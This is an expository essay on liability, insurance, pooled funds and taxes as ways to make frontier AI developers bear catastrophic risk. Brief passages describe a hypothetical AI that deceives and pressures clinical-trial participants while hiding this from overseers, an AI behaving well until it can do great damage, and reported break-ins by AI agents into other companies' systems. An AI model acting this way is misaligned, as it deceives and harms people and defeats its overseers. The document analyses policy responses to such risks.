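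American workers' compensation tested liability without fault on a large scale. In the 1910s, states began to make employers pay for injuries at work even if the employer had done nothing wrong, though they also limited the payments. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' inspectors and engineers looked for ways to prevent accidents. Machinery was also improving, so the law can't account for the whole decline. Workplace injuries were also frequent and easy to trace to one employer, whereas many AI harms will be rare and hard to trace to one company.

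### How high damages should be

Choi and colleagues show that setting damages equal to the full harm can make a developer too reluctant to release a system. Customers often value a product at more than they pay for it, so the developer collects only part of the benefit. If it pays for all of the harm, it will hold back some systems that would do more good than harm overall.

For a single developer with no rivals, they find that private and social incentives match when

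unpaid harm / liability = consumers' gain / profit.

Suppose a safe system would bring the developer a profit of 100 and its customers a gain of 300, while an unsafe one would do 2,000 in harm. Damages should then be 500. The unpaid harm is 1,500, three times the damages, just as the customers' gain is three times the profit. For a single release without testing, the damages affect the decision like this:

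| Damages | Developer releases if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 5% |

Society gains from a release when the chance of danger is below 17 percent, so damages of 100 are too low and damages of 2,000 are too high.

But firms in this model choose only when to release a system, and low damages weaken the incentive to make it safer. In the example, cutting the chance of danger by one percentage point is worth 24 to society, 6 to a developer that faces damages of 500, and 21 to one that faces the full 2,000. Weil would therefore charge developers for all the harm and subsidize the kinds of AI work that benefit others. Full damages plus a payment of 300 for each safe system would give the developer the same incentives as society, both for when to release a system and for how safe to make it. Taxpayers would bear the cost of that payment, whereas damages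 of 500 leave victims without three quarters of their compensation.

Two competing developers may each release early to get ahead of the other, even if damages are right for the two of them together. Higher damages can offset this. In the earlier release example, where the first firm kept 80 percent of the market, damages of 100 led both firms to release untested systems. By the same formulas, damages above about 131 would lead each firm to wait regardless of what the other did. The right amount therefore depends partly on how much a firm gains by being first, which a court would find hard to measure.

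### When the developer cannot pay

Raising damages beyond what a company owns doesn't increase its incentive to prevent harm. A company that can't pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion in harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $10 million. A $30 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

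A rival with $100 billion would expect to pay the full $100 million for the same risk. Liability therefore gives a $90 million advantage to the poorer developer, which is less able to compensate victims. A rich company might seek the same advantage by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

Some disasters would bankrupt any developer. Trout puts the cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion in the United States alone. A developer with $1 billion would lose the same amount if held liable for a disaster of either size. Victims and taxpayers would bear almost all of the loss.

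### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would add punitive damages (payments beyond what compensates the victim) to cover the larger risk the developer took.

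In the example above, the developer does not bear $90 million of the expected loss. If there is a 10 percent chance of a smaller warning case, the developer must expect to pay $900 million in punitive damages when one occurs, because 10 percent of $900 million is $90 million. The developer must also be able to pay the award. If the chance were 5 percent, the award would have to be $1.8 billion, which exceeds the developer's $1 billion in assets, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. With those assets, the proposal can fully correct the developer's incentives only if a warning case is at least nine times as likely as the disaster.

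Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, the system deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so the jury awards each participant another $20 million.

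Even $2 billion in punitive damages might be too little. If deployment had only a one in ten chance of leading to such a lawsuit, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The punitive damages would have to total $20 billion to deter it fully.

American courts would resist awards like these. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules to cover uninsurable risks. They could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but a constitutional limit on the ratio would be harder to remove.

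### Could courts make it work?

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil calls this a formidable challenge but notes that regulators face it too, since any safety rule implies some view of the risk. A jury would also know more than a regulator, because it would have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply to those who prefer regulation, but a regulator can require a test without estimating a probability, while a jury would need an estimate to set the award. If one expert puts the risk at 0.2 percent and another at 0.02 percent, the award in the clinical trial example could be $2 billion or $200 million, depending on which expert the jury believes.

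Awards that are too high don't make up for awards that are too low if the developer can't pay the high ones in full. Suppose the correct award against a developer with $1 billion is $900 million, but half of all juries would award $1.8 billion and the other half nothing. The average award is correct, but the developer can never pay more than $1 billion, so it expects to pay at most $500 million.

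The proposal also depends on warning cases coming before disasters. Weil accepts that it would fail if such cases were unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are. An AI system that behaved well until it could do great damage would produce no warning cases. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger and said that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small failure is linked to the risk of disaster. Developers would then owe the most for failures that they could only prevent in ways that also help prevent disasters. This is sensible, but it gives the jury a second quantity to estimate.

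The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of warning case the proposal needs, because the damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay. A jury could consider how likely the same failure was to hit a hospital or a power grid, but only if Hugging Face sued and refused to settle. Both companies might prefer a settlement, which would leave no public finding about the larger risk.

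Victims must also prove causation. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its freely available model to build a bioweapon. The developer could not be liable for election interference, because the law provides no compensation for that kind of harm. Liability can make developers pay for their own accidents, but not for the pressure they put on rivals to race. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then hurried out a dangerous system in response, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

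### Developer, deployer and user

Several parties usually contribute to an AI accident. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, summarizes how Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, traces responsibility through five sets of choices. A frontier developer normally sets the system's objective and trains it. The deployer makes much of the decision about where to deploy it and with what permissions, and the user gives it instructions. The developer and deployer share the task of monitoring it afterwards. Economists generally favour placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which may be the developer if training was flawed and the deployer if an agent was given access to a bank account it didn't need.

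The rule for dividing damages matters most when one party can't pay its share. Suppose a startup's agent, built on a frontier developer's model, does $50 million in damage. The court assigns 80 percent of the blame to the startup, which has $5 million, and 20 percent to the developer. If each pays only its own share, the victims get $15 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full amount from either party, so they get $50 million, of which the developer pays $45 million. This gives the developer good reason to check who is using its model. It may also refuse small customers or charge them more.

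The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would make developers liable for defective designs and for failing to warn of dangers. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that deployers would be liable for substantial changes or deliberate misuse. Otherwise, they could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. This would spare small businesses from paying for flaws they could not have found, but it may also give them less reason to look. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the term "developer" would include anyone who substantially modifies a system, so a company that retrained a model could take on the original developer's duties.

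The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers instead. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, doctors, lawyers and other professionals would be liable for errors in work they did with AI, while developers that disclosed how their systems worked would be shielded unless they acted recklessly. A doctor can check a diagnosis but can't retrain the model, so the bill would place the cost of errors on the party with fewer ways to reduce them.

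Contracts can shift the cost again. A developer can promise to cover its customers' damages, or require them to cover its own. The contract doesn't stop an injured stranger from suing either company, but it determines which one finally pays. Whom the law makes liable would hardly matter if deployers could bargain effectively. A startup facing $2 million of expected damages would pay up to $2 million less for the model, and the developer would gain by removing the risk if that cost less than the discount. In Tsoy's model, though, deployers bargain one by one, and the developer gets only part of what its safety work is worth to them. A startup's promise to cover $50 million is also worth little if the startup has only $5 million. According to Mondaq, the AI LEAD Act would make user agreements unenforceable if they waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

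### US law and proposals

The United States has no federal liability law for frontier AI, so victims depend mostly on general state law, which courts are still adapting to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for example, a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

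The new state laws for frontier developers deal mainly with matters other than liability. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, pay for annual audits. An earlier California bill would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Members of Congress took more interest in liability after AI agents began to break into other companies' systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties pushed in September 2026 for civil and criminal liability for users as well as developers. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

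Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined in November 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Customers have least reason to protect these people. The rule might not cover a model that helped a criminal exactly as asked. Its effect also depends on whether victims would have to prove carelessness, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections. Civil penalties can apply before a violation hurts anyone, but they don't compensate victims.

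Two other drafts would go further in some respects. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, combines negligence with strict liability and covers financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. The act would also apply joint and several liability when developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a federal duty of care. Their draft would override state AI laws, so it could reduce developers' liability in any state with a stricter rule. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

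### European law

The European Union gave up on a liability law for AI but extended its general product liability law to software. The proposed AI liability directive, published in 2022, would have helped victims sue careless companies under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after the incidents with AI agents, including calls for rules on harm done during testing, before a system goes on sale.

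The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both.

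The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law. A maker can also usually escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of frontier AI often cannot predict its behaviour, so this defence could excuse some of the failures that strict liability is supposed to discourage.

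### The case against broad liability

Critics argue that broad liability would keep useful AI off the market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act and a related bill would set back American AI and the economy. Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true only if the developer receives all the benefits, or if a subsidy makes up the difference, as Weil recommends. A liability law without the subsidy would be easier to pass, but could block some systems that do more good than harm.

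Vaccines protect even people who don't buy them, but lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to leave the market in the 1980s. Congress responded in 1986 by moving most claims to a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. An AI model that finds new medicines may similarly benefit people who never pay for it, but a chatbot that writes advertisements probably does not. A single liability rule for all AI would therefore be too strict for some uses or too lenient for others.

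Courts also make mistakes. A developer that expects juries to blame it for accidents it didn't cause may withdraw a safe product or spend money on paperwork that looks good at trial. Weil argues that strict liability removes one source of error because the court doesn't have to decide what counted as reasonable care in a highly technical field. The court must still decide what caused the harm and put a monetary value on it. The AI LEAD Act also applies to harm that occurred before its enactment, which adds a cost without a matching benefit because new damages cannot change how careful developers were before the law existed.

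Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. In 2005 the research organization RAND estimated that people harmed by asbestos had received about 42 cents of every dollar that companies and insurers spent on their claims, and that most of the rest went to lawyers and other legal expenses. The claims also drove dozens of companies into bankruptcy, often decades after workers had breathed in the fibres. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so even a verdict reached within five years would concern a system they had long since replaced. Weil proposes that legislatures set the rules in advance, so that developers can work out what they would owe before the first case reaches a jury.

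## Insurance and pooled liability

A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster has little financial reason to prevent one, however high the damages a court might award. Insurance can change this by giving victims a solvent insurer to collect from and giving that insurer a reason to make the developer careful. But it can also make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

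### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer agrees to pay a customer's losses, up to a limit, in return for a premium. Accidents cost it money, so it often acts like a regulator. It can charge risky customers more, refuse to cover those that skip certain precautions, inspect their operations and pay for research into preventing accidents. Trout recounts that when Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to address the new dangers of electricity. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge AI insurers to follow this precedent. Several of the coauthors work for insurers and brokers, which would gain from a larger market.

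The developer in the previous section had $1 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion in harm, and it turned down a $30 million safeguard that would have halved that chance. Suppose the law makes it insure the full $10 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium is $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it. Buying the $30 million safeguard therefore saves the developer $20 million overall.

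The developer would not choose this insurance, though, because it would pay $100 million to avoid damages that it expects to cost it only $10 million, with victims bearing the rest. If it insured only the $1 billion it could lose, the safeguard would cut its premium by $5 million, and it would again do without the safeguard.

An insurer may also fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone, such as the detection method described earlier, which cost 6 and was worth 4 to each of five developers. If those benefits came as fewer claims, one insurer covering all five would pay for the method, but if each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would wait for another to pay. This is one reason to prefer a single specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* recommends one, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers.

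### When the insurer cannot see the risk

The safeguard lowers the premium only if the insurer knows the developer has bought it. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by spending the $30 million. This is moral hazard, taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Without insurance, the safeguard would at least have saved the developer $5 million in expected damages, so insurance can leave the public worse off when the insurer can't observe the risk.

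Poor information also causes adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy cover. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with an expected loss of $50 million each, and the other half are careless, with an expected loss of $100 million each. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $75 million. Some careful developers decide that this is too much and leave. The average claim and the premium then rise towards $100 million, and more careful developers leave. Compulsory insurance would stop them leaving, but each careful developer would then pay $25 million towards its careless rivals' losses, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

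Crude premiums can still do some good. Trout points out that charging by company size or scale of deployment makes rapid expansion more expensive, even if the insurer can't judge how careful the company is.

Cyber insurance, which covers break-ins and other computer failures, is the most discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use its history to argue in Lawfare that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements that they enforced unevenly, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. The insurers also lacked data because, according to a post by the Institute for Law & AI, most companies didn't have to report attacks and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

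CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, largely accepts this account. It argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never became a good regulator, because insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems. CSIS concludes that AI insurers need shared incident data, common standards and independent checks from the start. Its support for independent checks is unsurprising, since the analysis was funded by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private checkers for AI. But Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, also want compulsory incident data.

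Trout is more hopeful, because cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as a second login step. These measures work for a business with an exposed server, but insurers can learn much less from them about how a frontier developer trains or tests an unreleased model. CSIS cites an insurance broker's finding that restricted access to the most capable models leaves insurers pricing "uncertainty rather than risk".

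### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring AI catastrophes. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. To address this, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act caps what reactor owners owe for a nuclear accident. In return, they assume all liability to the public up to that cap, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences.

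Compensation comes from several layers. The amounts below are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory private insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million per site |
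| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The cap is therefore about $16.3 billion. A retrospective premium is a payment due only after an accident. If one plant did $2 billion in damage, its insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would split the other $1.5 billion, at nearly $16 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe almost $160 million for an accident at another company's plant. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so after the largest accidents victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount.

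The government's share was originally much larger. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for Congress, describes how the 1957 scheme combined $60 million of private insurance with a $500 million federal guarantee. In 1975 Congress began to replace the guarantee with payments from reactor owners. By 1982 there were 80 large reactors, enough for private money to exceed the original $560 million, and the guarantee effectively ended for those reactors.

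The scheme's biggest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million. By Arceneaux and colleagues' figures, $42 million of this was compensation, or 59 cents of every dollar, compared with 42 cents for asbestos claims. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Reactor owners have never had to pay the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how readily they would.

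In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants, because they inspect plants, rate their safety and model the risks. Government inspectors and the operators' inspections of one another also contributed, so the insurers' share is hard to measure. Trout therefore recommends insurance for AI as a supplement to regulation.

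### Is the cap a subsidy?

An accident like the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan could cause damage well above the cap. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and Arceneaux and colleagues put total damages above $200 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the combined cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

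The nuclear industry says it receives no subsidy because it pays for all the insurance the act requires. The economist Anthony Heyes replies in the magazine Regulation (2002) that the subsidy is the insurance it doesn't have to buy. If the government paid for a driver's insurance, the driver would be better off even without a crash. Heyes's argument seems plainly right, so the dispute is over how large the subsidy is.

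One academic estimate reached $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes co-wrote a correction that cut it to about a tenth, then called both figures unreliable because they assume that insurers know the true risk. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated only about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. It assumed a $500 billion accident three times in every 100 million years, but those figures give $15,000 a year, so its estimate doesn't follow from them.

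A cap also reduces the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. The effect is limited for a reactor owner, because a meltdown destroys the owner's plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims from the public. A frontier developer whose model helped someone make a weapon would still have its data centres, so the same cap would reduce the developer's incentive to be careful more than the reactor owner's.

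### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman bases this on the state funds that protect a bankrupt insurer's customers by charging the surviving insurers.

Suppose firm A's model does $20 billion in damage. A's insurer pays $1 billion and A pays $5 billion, which is everything it has. Four other developers, B through E, owe the remaining $14 billion. B is the market leader, and E is a newcomer with a lot of computing power but few sales.

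| Firm | Share of the four firms' revenue | Share of their computing power | Owes under equal shares | Owes by revenue | Owes by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 40% | $3.5bn | $7.0bn | $5.6bn |
| C | 30% | 20% | $3.5bn | $4.2bn | $2.8bn |
| D | 15% | 10% | $3.5bn | $2.1bn | $1.4bn |
| E | 5% | 30% | $3.5bn | $0.7bn | $4.2bn |

Equal shares are simple, but they are hardest on small firms, and if D or E can't pay, victims again won't be fully compensated. Shares based on revenue charge the most to firms that can probably afford it, but they let E train very capable models while paying little. Shares based on computing power would better reflect how dangerous a firm's models could be, though they would also charge a developer more for running more safety experiments.

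None of these rules rewards care directly. If firm C halved its own chance of causing a disaster, it would still owe the same amount for a disaster caused by firm A. Friedman suggests a formula combining computing power, model size and revenue, meant to approximate each firm's risk. To reward care, the formula would also have to include something like audit results, which firms would have strong reason to dispute.

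The proposal's main attraction is that it gives rivals a reason to watch one another. Suppose the chance of A's disaster is 1 percent, and a $40 million safeguard would halve it. A would save $25 million in expected damages and perhaps $5 million on its premium, which is $10 million less than the safeguard costs, so it wouldn't buy it. But the other four would save $70 million between them, or $17.5 million each under equal shares, so any one of them could give A the missing $10 million and still gain.

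Each developer would prefer another firm to make the payment. Friedman expects developers to solve this by agreeing to share safety tools, accept outside audits or form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more. Large American law firms already insure one another this way. The agreements would require access to information that developers normally keep secret, and a firm could exaggerate a rival's risks to slow it down. Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

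Pooling does not weaken A's incentive if the others pay only after A's money has run out, because A loses the same $5 billion with or without the pool. The incentive weakens if the pool starts paying earlier. If the pool took over once A had paid $3 billion, the safeguard would be worth $20 million to A instead of $30 million.

Friedman nonetheless considers having other developers contribute before the firm at fault goes bankrupt, because bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or send the firm's staff to less careful companies. Contributions could begin once damages reach a fixed sum or a percentage of what the firm could pay, or when a government agency decides. The law could treat them as a loan that the firm must repay, to preserve its incentive to avoid harm.

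The pool depends on its members' ability to pay, and a disaster at one AI developer could frighten investors away from all of them just when they had to pay. Nuclear reactor owners are better placed because they can pay in instalments while people keep buying electricity. Five AI companies also couldn't cover a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. And the pool pays nothing unless a court first finds a member liable.

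### Insurers retreat from AI

Most insurance for AI accidents is what insurers call silent coverage, in which a business's general policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The premiums don't reflect the AI risk, and nobody inspects for it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

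Insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators to approve such exclusions, and regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests by April 2026. One insurer's proposed wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was used. In July, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

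When an insurance policy excludes AI losses, the business bears them itself, which gives it some reason to be careful. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect anything, and the business may be unable to pay victims.

Specialist insurers have started to sell the cover that others are removing. Munich Re pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass tests against a safety standard every quarter, which is a small-scale form of regulation by insurance. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such products will develop as cyber insurance did and that fears about uninsurable AI are exaggerated. They may be right about chatbots that give bad advice, but a $50 million policy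 is far too small to cover a catastrophe.

Frontier developers have little insurance against AI risks. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic had to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it is a poor regulator of its parent because the parent controls it.

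Developers also pass risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A startup that pays $200,000 a year for a model could normally recover no more than that from OpenAI, even if a faulty agent did $50 million in damage. If its insurer has excluded AI, the startup must pay the rest itself or go bankrupt.

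### The case for compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, calls for compulsory liability insurance. It objects to plans that would let developers choose and pay their own certifiers. Developers would pay insurers too, but an insurer loses its own money if it approves a dangerous system. This is an advantage, though the history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers competing for customers may still ask too few questions.

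*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks. It would leave routine accidents to the ordinary market and prevent developers from meeting the requirement through captive insurers, which they own themselves. Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which could inspect its members and pay for safety research. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint company to provide the cover, probably at higher premiums.

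Critics object that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. Trout answers that every new risk lacks a record, and that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That proved roughly right, unlike a government report's estimate of one per 20,000 years. But reactors changed slowly, whereas Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Even a careful estimate of AI risk may therefore be out of date before the policy expires.

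Insurers find it harder to cover losses that happen together. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy $10 million of cover and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will have to pay more than $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $10 billion. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments.

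The insurer must also have that $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting it at risk, the annual premium rises by $500 million, so customers pay $600 million to insure against an average loss of $100 million. Compulsory insurance for the largest disasters could therefore cost developers several times the harm they are expected to cause. Some would raise prices, and small ones might close. Retrospective premiums avoid much of this cost because companies keep the money until it is needed to pay claims.

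AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the cash if a defined AI disaster occurred. The bonds would draw on more capital than insurers have. However, investors would still demand a high return, and holders of a widely traded bond may have less reason than an insurer to inspect the developer.

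### Government as the last insurer

Governments have often stepped in when private insurers would not cover a disaster. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then quickly restricted cover for terrorism. Construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without that cover, and in 2002 Congress agreed to bear part of the losses from future attacks. Britain had set up a similar scheme in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would withdraw just as suddenly after an AI disaster, turning $100 billion of direct damage into trillions of dollars of lost output.

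CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop for AI before that happens. It prefers the nuclear insurance model to the terrorism one, which Trout and colleagues regard as a subsidy that has encouraged moral hazard. They suggest about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses above both. CSIS would wait for better loss data and define an AI catastrophe in law to avoid years of litigation over what counts.

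CSIS warns that AI is harder to define and contain than nuclear power. Reactors are few, their locations are known and one agency oversees them, whereas a flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A liability scheme like the nuclear industry's therefore suits the few frontier developers better than every business that uses AI.

CSIS argues that if AI proves insurable, the government backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. Heyes's point about car insurance applies here too. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that the government will have to pay $50 billion, its promise is worth $50 million a year to the companies it protects. Unless the companies pay for that promise, taxpayers are subsidizing them, and a developer that takes more risk gets a larger subsidy.

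Trout (2024) proposes a federal AI Disaster Insurance Program that developers of models above a training threshold would have to join, with riskier developers paying higher fees. The government would insure developers directly so that it could use the fees to influence how they behave. It would then need to judge each developer's risk, which private insurers find difficult. Trout also notes that governments would be judgment-proof too in a disaster that threatened human survival. Fees could still discourage developers from taking that risk, even though nobody would be left to compensate.

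## Taxes, caps and tradable permits

A government can charge a developer for risk without selling it insurance. For the developer that turned down a $30 million safeguard against a $10 billion disaster, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. The tax is due before any accident, so it works even on a developer that could never pay for the disaster. But the money goes to the government, and victims receive none of it unless the law sets it aside for them.

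A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the external cost of an activity. It is named after Arthur Pigou, who introduced the idea in 1920. Unlike a ban, the tax lets a company continue an activity that is worth more than the harm it does.

To give developers a reason to reduce harm, the tax has to rise and fall with it. In the liability example, monitoring a rented AI agent cost 10 and cut its harm from 30 to 12. If the tax were 30 on an unmonitored agent and 12 on a monitored one, the developer would save 18 in tax by spending 10 on monitoring. A flat tax of 12 on every agent would raise the price of agents, so customers would rent fewer, but the developer would still save 10 per agent by not monitoring them.

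### The gain from trade

A government can also fix the amount of harm and let the market set the price. It issues a limited number of permits, each allowing one unit of a harmful activity, and lets firms sell them to one another. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) traces this idea to the economist J. H. Dales in 1968.

Suppose two firms must cut ten units of harm between them. One can cut a unit for $1 million, while the other must spend $3 million. If each cuts five units, they spend $5 million and $15 million, or $20 million in total. If they can trade, the second firm buys five permits from the first for, say, $2 million each and cuts nothing. The first firm makes all ten cuts for $10 million and receives $10 million for its permits. The harm falls by the same amount, the total cost is $10 million instead of $20 million, and each firm is $5 million better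 off.

Who pays also depends on whether the government gives the permits away or auctions them. Free permits give existing firms a valuable asset, while an auction makes firms pay for the harm they still do, with the money going to taxpayers.

### When a cap is safer than a tax

A regulator that knew every firm's costs could get the same result from a tax or a cap, but it usually doesn't know them, and its mistakes have different effects under each. Suppose an activity does little harm up to 100 units and causes a catastrophe beyond that. The regulator sets a tax of $2 million a unit, believing this will hold firms to 100. If cutting back costs them $3 million a unit, they will pay the tax and exceed 100 units. A cap would have held them to 100, but at a higher cost than the regulator expected.

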